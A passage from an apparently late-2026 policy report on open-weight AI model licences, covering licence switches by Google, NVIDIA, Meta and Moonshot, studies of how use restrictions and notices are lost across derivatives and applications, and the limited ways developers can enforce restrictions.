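Some of DeepSeek's models remained restricted after the change. Models released under the earlier licence kept it unless DeepSeek relicensed them. DeepSeek also published smaller models, made by training Llama and Qwen models on R1's answers, and Chae and colleagues note that these remain subject to the original models' licences. A user who sees "MIT" on one of the Llama-based versions therefore still has to follow Meta's policy. Chae and colleagues also write that DeepSeek applies its own licence to its other models, but that statement is out of date for R1.

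Google switched to Apache 2.0 with Gemma 4 in April 2026. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), the announcement on its open-source blog, gives three reasons: autonomy, control and clarity. Autonomy means that people can build on the models however they like. Clarity means that developers understand Apache 2.0 and can work "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service", as they had needed to do under Google's own terms for two years.

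The remaining reason is control, which means users can run the model privately on their own computers. They could already do that with earlier Gemma models, so control does not explain the new licence.

Competition is a likely motive for Google's decision to drop its restrictions, although Google did not mention competitors. Nor did it say that the restrictions had failed or were unenforceable. Among the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026, Qwen models, most of them under Apache 2.0, outnumbered Gemma models by more than five to one. A company whose lawyers had already approved Apache 2.0 could adopt those Qwen models without another review, but would have had to study Google's terms before using Gemma. The two families also differed in many other ways, so the figures can't show how many users Google lost because of its licence.

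Google's use restrictions still apply to its safety model ShieldGemma 2, which suggests that Google chose a more attractive licence for its new main model without rejecting use restrictions in principle.

### NVIDIA and Meta

In May 2026, NVIDIA moved to OpenMDW, a permissive licence that the Linux Foundation published in 2025 for models and the files that come with them. It grants permission under copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights, so users are covered whichever of these turns out to protect weights. It places no limits on the model's output. Anyone who distributes the model must keep the licence and the notices of origin, and users lose their rights if they start a patent lawsuit over the model.

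Under the 2025 version of NVIDIA's own Open Model License, users automatically lost their rights if they disabled a safety guardrail without adding a substantially similar one. This term protected a deployment safeguard directly, whereas most restrictive licences only list forbidden uses. OpenMDW has no equivalent term. It probably appeals to NVIDIA partly because several developers share it, so users don't have to read a new licence for each company.

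Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 in August 2026, after years of using the Llama licence. Amanda Brock, who heads the open-technology group OpenUK, called it "markedly different from Llama" because the new licence has no commercial restrictions (Saini, 2026, *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*).

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a 6,500-word essay with the model. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he criticised US restrictions he believes benefit foreign labs. Futurum's *Meta Reopens Its Models* lists his policy proposals, including looser US limits on training data for open models and legal protection for distillation (training one model on another's output).

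These arguments support releasing American models openly, but they would apply equally to a model under the Llama licence. Saini's summary gives a more specific explanation, which is that Meta wanted to win developers back from Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. That is an outside interpretation, but it fits the choice of licence better because GLM-5.2 carries the equally permissive MIT licence.

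### New models with custom terms

Two months later, Meta used a custom licence again. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion weights, about 27 times as many as Muse Glimmer. Meta released it on 15 October under a new Muse Model License, whose "limited commercial terms" let many developers use the model for free. Others will presumably have to pay or make a separate arrangement.

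In the announcement, Meta mentions the licence only in connection with commercial use. It addresses the risks of open weights instead by giving the model extra safety training and testing it against its release thresholds. Meta may have used Apache 2.0 for the small model to attract developers and kept more control over the large one because it is worth more, though Meta has not said so.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI also chose a custom licence for Kimi K3. It had released an earlier model, Kimi K2, under the MIT licence with one added condition. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue had to display "Kimi K2" prominently.

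Kimi K2's extra condition protected the developer's reputation and did not address harmful uses. Together with Muse Spark Open, it suggests that some developers would rather keep commercial terms than bans on misuse. That would make sense, because a company with 100 million users has money, can't hide what it is doing and is much easier to find than a fraudster with a downloaded model. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern.

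### An Apache-style licence with a use policy

Chae and colleagues propose a compromise that would keep most of Apache 2.0 and attach an acceptable use policy. Their draft replaces software terms such as "Source" with "Model" and "Output", and the NOTICE file with the model card. Like Meta's licence, it grants permission under intellectual property "or other rights". A new section states that the licence gives no rights over training data.

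The important addition is section 10, which would require any use of the model, its derivatives and its output to comply with the law and with the attached policy. The developer could terminate the licence immediately after a "material breach". This is milder than Llama's rule, under which Meta may terminate if the user breaks any term. The researchers adopted the Llama 4 policy instead of writing a new list of forbidden uses, because they consider it close to current industry standards.

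A user who broke Chae and colleagues' policy could lose permission to use the model. EleutherAI's request for a risk assessment is outside the licence, so a user can ignore it without losing that permission. A developer could add "deploy the model without assessing its risks" to the list of forbidden uses, although Chae and colleagues do not suggest this.

Their draft has several mistakes that could defeat its purpose:

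- **The definition of the licence.** Section 1 still defines the licence as sections 1 to 9, as in the original Apache text. The permission in section 2 depends on "the terms and conditions of this License", so a user could argue that it doesn't depend on section 10. The words "Notwithstanding Section 2" in section 10 give the developer a reply.
- **Revocation.** Section 2 still describes the permission as irrevocable, while section 10 lets the developer end it.
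- **People who receive a finished product.** Chae and colleagues borrowed a sentence from the Llama licence, where it exempts these people from the 700-million-user limit. In the draft it appears in the section that grants permission, so read literally it would take their permission away.

A lawyer could correct these problems quickly, but the flow-down terms would need more work. People who pass on the model would have to include a copy of the licence, and the draft policy forbids them to "allow others to use" the model for banned purposes. Unlike the Gemma terms, the draft does not require them to make the restrictions enforceable in their own agreements.

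The doubts about copyright and consent also apply to the draft. If US copyright law does not protect weights, section 10 would have force only as a contract, and the licence has no step where users accept it. Chae and colleagues recommend adding one at download, but people who got the model elsewhere would not go through it.

They expect researchers to worry that restrictions could discourage legitimate work, and reply that clear rules would create "safe harbors" for it. None of the eleven sections in their draft exempts research, so a team studying how easily a model produces scams would have to rely on the developer's goodwill or a generous reading of the policy.

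Developers would also have to want the licence. It would not count as open source under the OSI's definition, and even lawyers who knew Apache 2.0 well would have to study the changes, which is some of the reading that DeepSeek and Google said they wanted to spare developers. The attached policy comes from Meta, which did not use it for Muse Glimmer.

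## What happens to notices and restrictions once a model is copied, changed or misused?

Notices and restrictions often disappear when people copy a model, adapt it or build software on it. Researchers who traced licences from Hugging Face to GitHub found that very few applications carried the use-restricted licence of the model they relied on. If someone breaks a restriction, the developer can object in public or ask a host to remove a copy, but can't take back the weights. No published study appears to have measured whether notices or licences reduce misuse.

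### A deleted policy and shorter model cards

OpenAI put its gpt-oss usage policy in a separate file, which makes it easy to remove. The user Kenan023214 deleted the gpt-oss-20b policy from one Hugging Face repository without giving a reason, in a change recorded as *Delete USAGE_POLICY*.

The deletion probably broke no rule. Apache 2.0 requires redistributors to pass on the licence and keep attribution notices, and the policy is neither. Little was lost, because the policy was only a request to obey the law. But anyone could remove a long policy just as easily, and later visitors would have to check the repository's edit history to learn that it had existed.

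Notices can also disappear without anyone deleting them, because people who publish a derivative usually write a new model card. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million Hugging Face models. Where a model and its derivative both had cards, the derivative's card was about half as long on average. About 30% of derivatives had cards with wording such as "automatically generated", which probably came from fine-tuning software. Such software can fill in the training settings, but it has no information about whether anyone assessed the model for bias.

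Laufer and colleagues measured the length of the cards, not their safety content. A shorter card could leave out benchmark results and keep the warnings, or link to the original card. Chae and colleagues nevertheless worry that safety information becomes separated from derivatives. They suggest that developers sign model cards cryptographically and that hosts automatically copy key information to each derivative. A signature would reveal changes to a card, but it wouldn't stop a publisher from leaving the card out.

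### Licences lost between models

Laufer and colleagues also compared licences across 320,065 pairs of a model and its derivative. In 15% of them, the derivative had a different licence, usually one with fewer restrictions. When people replaced the Gemma licence, for example, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT. The researchers suspect that the appeal of openness outweighs the fear of enforcement.

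Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Supply Chain Galaxy*, checked the licence labels of 908,449 models that had a recorded parent or derivative. They found that 13.2% had failed to inherit restrictive terms from an earlier model. A typical case was a derivative of Llama 3 labelled Apache 2.0. The results varied with how people had made the derivative:

| Method | Parents with no licence label | Derivatives with no licence label | Restrictive licence replaced by a permissive one |
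|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 10.2% | 25.9% | 8.1% |
| Adapter | 4.5% | 56.7% | 1.6% |
| Quantization | 22.0% | 29.7% | 4.1% |
| Merging | 35.9% | 62.5% | 3.0% |

A false label is worse for a careful deployer than a missing one, because a missing label gives the deployer a reason to investigate, while "Apache 2.0" on a Llama derivative suggests that there are no further restrictions to look for. Han and colleagues think some fine-tuners relabel models because they have invested heavily in training and believe the result is an independent work.

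The last column understates the problem because its percentages are of all derivatives made by each method, including those whose parents had no restrictions to lose. If a quarter of the fine-tuned models had restrictively licensed parents, the 8.1% that switched to a permissive licence would be almost a third of that quarter.

Merged models are especially hard to check. Han and colleagues describe one that lists three parents but has 19 ancestors, including Llama 3 and a model with a ban on commercial use. A deployer who read only the three parents' licences could miss some of the ancestors' terms. Han and colleagues present their software's results as signs of risk, not legal findings, and the software relies on the labels and family links that publishers declare.

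### Licences lost between models and applications

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced models into finished software. They searched GitHub for Python files that named any of 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" on Hugging Face, then analysed the code to confirm that it loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. This left 136,375 software repositories using 6,999 models.

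Next, the researchers compared each model's licence with the licences in the repositories that used it. By their rules, 35.5% of 362,424 comparisons showed a violation, mostly because a permissive licence had replaced a restrictive one. Where a model had a licence written for machine learning, such as OpenRAIL or Llama's, the application using it kept a licence of that kind in only 0.4% of cases.

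A second study by the same team a year later, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. It found that 4.2% of the links from models to applications kept a machine-learning licence, up from 0.4% in the first study. For StarCoder, a model that writes code, 314 of the 321 applications with a known licence had dropped the licence label. The second study covered only models that declared their training datasets, which just 7.1% of Hugging Face models do, so the increase doesn't show that people became more careful.

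These figures don't mean that almost every application broke the model's licence, because an application can contain an instruction to fetch StarCoder from Hugging Face without containing StarCoder. Its developers can put their own code under MIT without claiming that MIT covers the model. The 35.5% figure also depends heavily on the rules for what counts as a violation. When the researchers applied the rules behind an EU licensing tool to the same data, the rate was 3.2%, although they point out that those rules overlook licences written for AI.

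The studies give stronger evidence that someone who read only an application's licence would almost never discover that the application's model came with a list of forbidden uses.

Even the notices that permissive licences require are often missing. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 4,077 models labelled with the permissive licences MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Where a model did include the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% of applications kept the notice. Developers are probably no more likely to keep a safety notice that they are not required to keep.

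Some developers correct their licences when told of a problem. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, reported 60 apparent licence conflicts to software projects. Developers had confirmed 11 and fixed 8 by the time of writing. Six of the confirmed conflicts involved AI-specific licences. The researchers also found at least one conflict in 52% of the supply chains they studied, but this figure is weak evidence of how often use restrictions are lost because it includes mismatches between MIT and Apache 2.0, which lawyers generally consider compatible.

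### Hosts that add terms

A model can also gain licence terms when another company redistributes it. NVIDIA's catalogue puts the larger gpt-oss model under NVIDIA's own licence. NVIDIA's *GPT OSS 20B Overview* states that the NVIDIA Community Model License governs use of the smaller one, and lists Apache 2.0 under "Additional Information". Higher up, the page advertises the Apache licence as a chance to "build freely". It doesn't mention OpenAI's usage policy.

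NVIDIA also adds its own safety notice, asking developers to make sure that the model meets the requirements of their industry and use case, and to address unforeseen misuse. OpenAI's one-line policy contains no such request. NVIDIA's page includes results from OpenAI's refusal tests, which OpenAI publishes in a separate document rather than in its README. A deployer could therefore learn more about safety from NVIDIA's page than from OpenAI's download page.

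NVIDIA names its Open Model License as the governing terms for a newer Gemma model, and lists Apache 2.0, the Gemma Terms of Use and the Gemma Prohibited Use Policy as additional information. Google dropped those Gemma terms when it moved to Apache 2.0 with Gemma 4, partly to make the rules clearer. A reader would have to work out which of the four documents applied.

NVIDIA can set conditions for its hosted service and for software it has written, but it can't cancel the permission that OpenAI or Google gave under Apache 2.0. A deployer who disliked NVIDIA's terms could download the same weights from those companies instead.

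### Restrictions that developers can't monitor

Many developers want use restrictions even though they have no good way to find out whether people follow them. In March 2024, McDuff and colleagues launched a website where anyone could generate a Responsible AI License (RAIL). By May 2025, people had created 308 licences, not counting obvious tests. Each contained ten standard restrictions, and about half of users added more, up to a limit of fifteen. Clauses about disinformation were among the most popular, while fewer people chose clauses about warfare, injury or death.

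The researchers conclude that tools for tracking adherence are "severely lacking". Software can scan a project for material under a RAIL, but it can't detect how people use that material, because a hospital and a fraudster might run the same code.

Developers could try to mark their models with a fingerprint, which is a hidden behaviour that identifies the model, or a watermark, which is a pattern in its output. Either might show which model produced a message, but someone would still have to find the message and decide whether it broke a licence clause. Universities and small companies, which created many of the 308 licences, have few resources for that work.

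McDuff and colleagues suggest public channels for reporting violations. They add that, because models and their output are hard to trace, developers may try to support the licence by making a model perform badly in certain fields.

### Llama and China's military

The best-known apparent breach involves Meta's Llama. Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) describes a paper by six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights to create ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting military decisions. In a separate paper, two researchers at a state aviation company described using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic warfare.

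Meta's acceptable use policy banned military uses. The company's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use by the Chinese military was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Pomfret and Pang don't report any legal action. Meta could have terminated the researchers' licence, which would have obliged them to delete the model, but it had no way to check whether they had done so or to disable their copy.

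It is unclear how much ChatBIT gained from Llama. The researchers used only 100,000 military dialogues, which a Meta vice president called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the data behind most language models. They did not say whether anyone had put the tool into service. Meta told Gizmodo that the alleged role of one "outdated" model was irrelevant because Chinese companies were releasing open models of their own. If Meta is right, the ban would have protected very little even if the researchers had followed it.

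Days later, Gizmodo reported that Meta was making Llama available to US agencies and contractors for defence and national security work. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, mentions this change among cases in which Western companies appeared to ignore their ethical principles. Meta also invites governments, researchers and others to ask permission for prohibited uses and decides case by case, so the ban gave it some influence over organisations willing to ask.

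Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* argues that Meta's policy "has no teeth" because Meta releases the weights. This largely holds for the Chinese researchers who built ChatBIT. Meta could call their use unauthorised under the Llama licence, but they still had the model. Apache 2.0 would have given them permission to build ChatBIT, and Meta could only have disapproved.

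The case became public because the researchers published a paper that named Llama. People who want to hide a breach wouldn't do that, so the known breaches are probably a small and unusual sample.

### Lawsuits and removals

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have sued anyone for breaking a use restriction on an open-weight language model, or to have publicly terminated a licence for that reason. The clearest evidence is from 2025, when Henderson and Lemley wrote that developers had not sued over such terms, and McDuff and colleagues described the clauses as untested in court. Developers may have settled some disputes privately.

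Hosts have occasionally removed models. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), Hugging Face removed two models relating to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, one in 2022 and one in 2023. Judging by their names, both were singing-voice models. Hugging Face staff cited section 4 of the underlying project's licence to explain the decision. By November 2023, Hugging Face had listed only ten takedown requests from governments and companies.

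A removal like this doesn't require a lawsuit or proof of financial loss. It also makes the model harder to find, which may be enough to stop casual users. But it doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded, and someone can upload the model elsewhere.

### What a developer can still do

A developer that uses a restrictive licence has a few more options than one that publishes a safety notice with a permissive release.

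| Response | Permissive release with a notice | Licence with use restrictions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect reports of misuse | Yes | Yes | The developer can't switch off the copy |
| Ask a host to remove a model | Yes, under the host's own rules | Yes, and the developer can also cite the licence | Existing copies still work |
| End the user's permission | Not for harmful use | Yes, if the licence allows it | The user can ignore the decision |
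| Sue over the use | Usually no grounds in the licence | Possibly, for breach of contract or copyright | The developer has to find the user, and the law is uncertain |
| Make a trademark claim | Yes, if someone misuses its name | Yes, if someone misuses its name | Doesn't help if the user avoids the name |
| Criticise the use publicly | Yes | Yes, and the developer can call it unauthorised | Affects only people who care about their reputation |

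OpenAI has a form for reporting gpt-oss output that violates its policies, and asks for as much detail as possible. It could use the reports to decide what to fix in its next model or to contact a host. But people can only report output they know came from gpt-oss, and someone who receives a fraudulent email usually can't tell which model wrote it.

Trademark claims don't depend on whether copyright protects model weights. If a company sold a gpt-oss chatbot as "OpenAI's official medical adviser", OpenAI could object to the name under either kind of licence. It would have no trademark claim against a fraudster who used the model without mentioning OpenAI.

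### Evidence about misuse

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software originally designed to test an organisation's defences. Attackers combined this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

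The agency's phrase "open models" could cover models under any licence, so the report doesn't show that permissive licences led to more attacks. Unauthorised hacking is a crime, and people who ignore criminal law are unlikely to obey an acceptable use policy. The report's reference to resellers shows that some attackers also get illegal access to models that companies offer only through their own services, where the companies can monitor use and close accounts.

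In a November 2025 update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* noted that people had fine-tuned many open-weight models specifically for harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards. This shows that some people want such models, but it doesn't show how much harm they have done with them.

No study appears to link notices or licences to rates of misuse, and such a link would be hard to establish. Suppose researchers found 100 cases of fraud involving a model under Apache 2.0 and 20 involving one with use restrictions. If the first model had a million users and the second had 100,000, the restricted model would have twice as many known cases per user. That difference wouldn't show that restrictions encourage fraud, because the restricted model might write more convincing emails. Researchers also lack reliable counts of users, since one download can serve thousands of people and many are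 never used.

Developers therefore have to choose a licence without this evidence. The Japanese project LLM-jp released its LLM-jp-4 models under Apache 2.0. Its *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) argues that people who intend to misuse a model may ignore its licence, so restrictions can burden responsible users without stopping misuse. LLM-jp adds that users still have social and ethical responsibilities beyond the licence terms.

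### Careful, careless and malicious users

LLM-jp's argument is strongest for malicious users. Someone who uses a downloaded model to write false insurance claims already risks prison. A ban in the licence adds a small risk of being sued, because the developer would first have to find them, and a request in the model card adds no further risk.

Careful deployers are much more likely to respond to notices and restrictions. If the insurer in the earlier examples reads that a model needs supervision, it can add human review or choose another model. If the licence bans the insurer's intended use, its lawyers will probably stop the project or ask for permission. But the insurer can't respond to a warning it hasn't seen, and if it downloads a fine-tuned copy with an automatically generated card, it may have to trace the model back to the original developer to find the warning. Careful deployers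 therefore lose the most when notices disappear, and most of the burden of vague restrictions also falls on them.

Careless deployers don't intend harm, but they may never open the model card. A start-up might copy a command from a tutorial and have a chatbot running within minutes. Neither a notice nor a restriction would affect it unless someone brought the terms to its attention, for example through a form before download or a message from a researcher. Developers fixed eight licence conflicts after hearing from Wang and colleagues, which suggests that a direct message sometimes works. However, fixing a licence conflict is usually much easier than adding human review to a product that customers already use.
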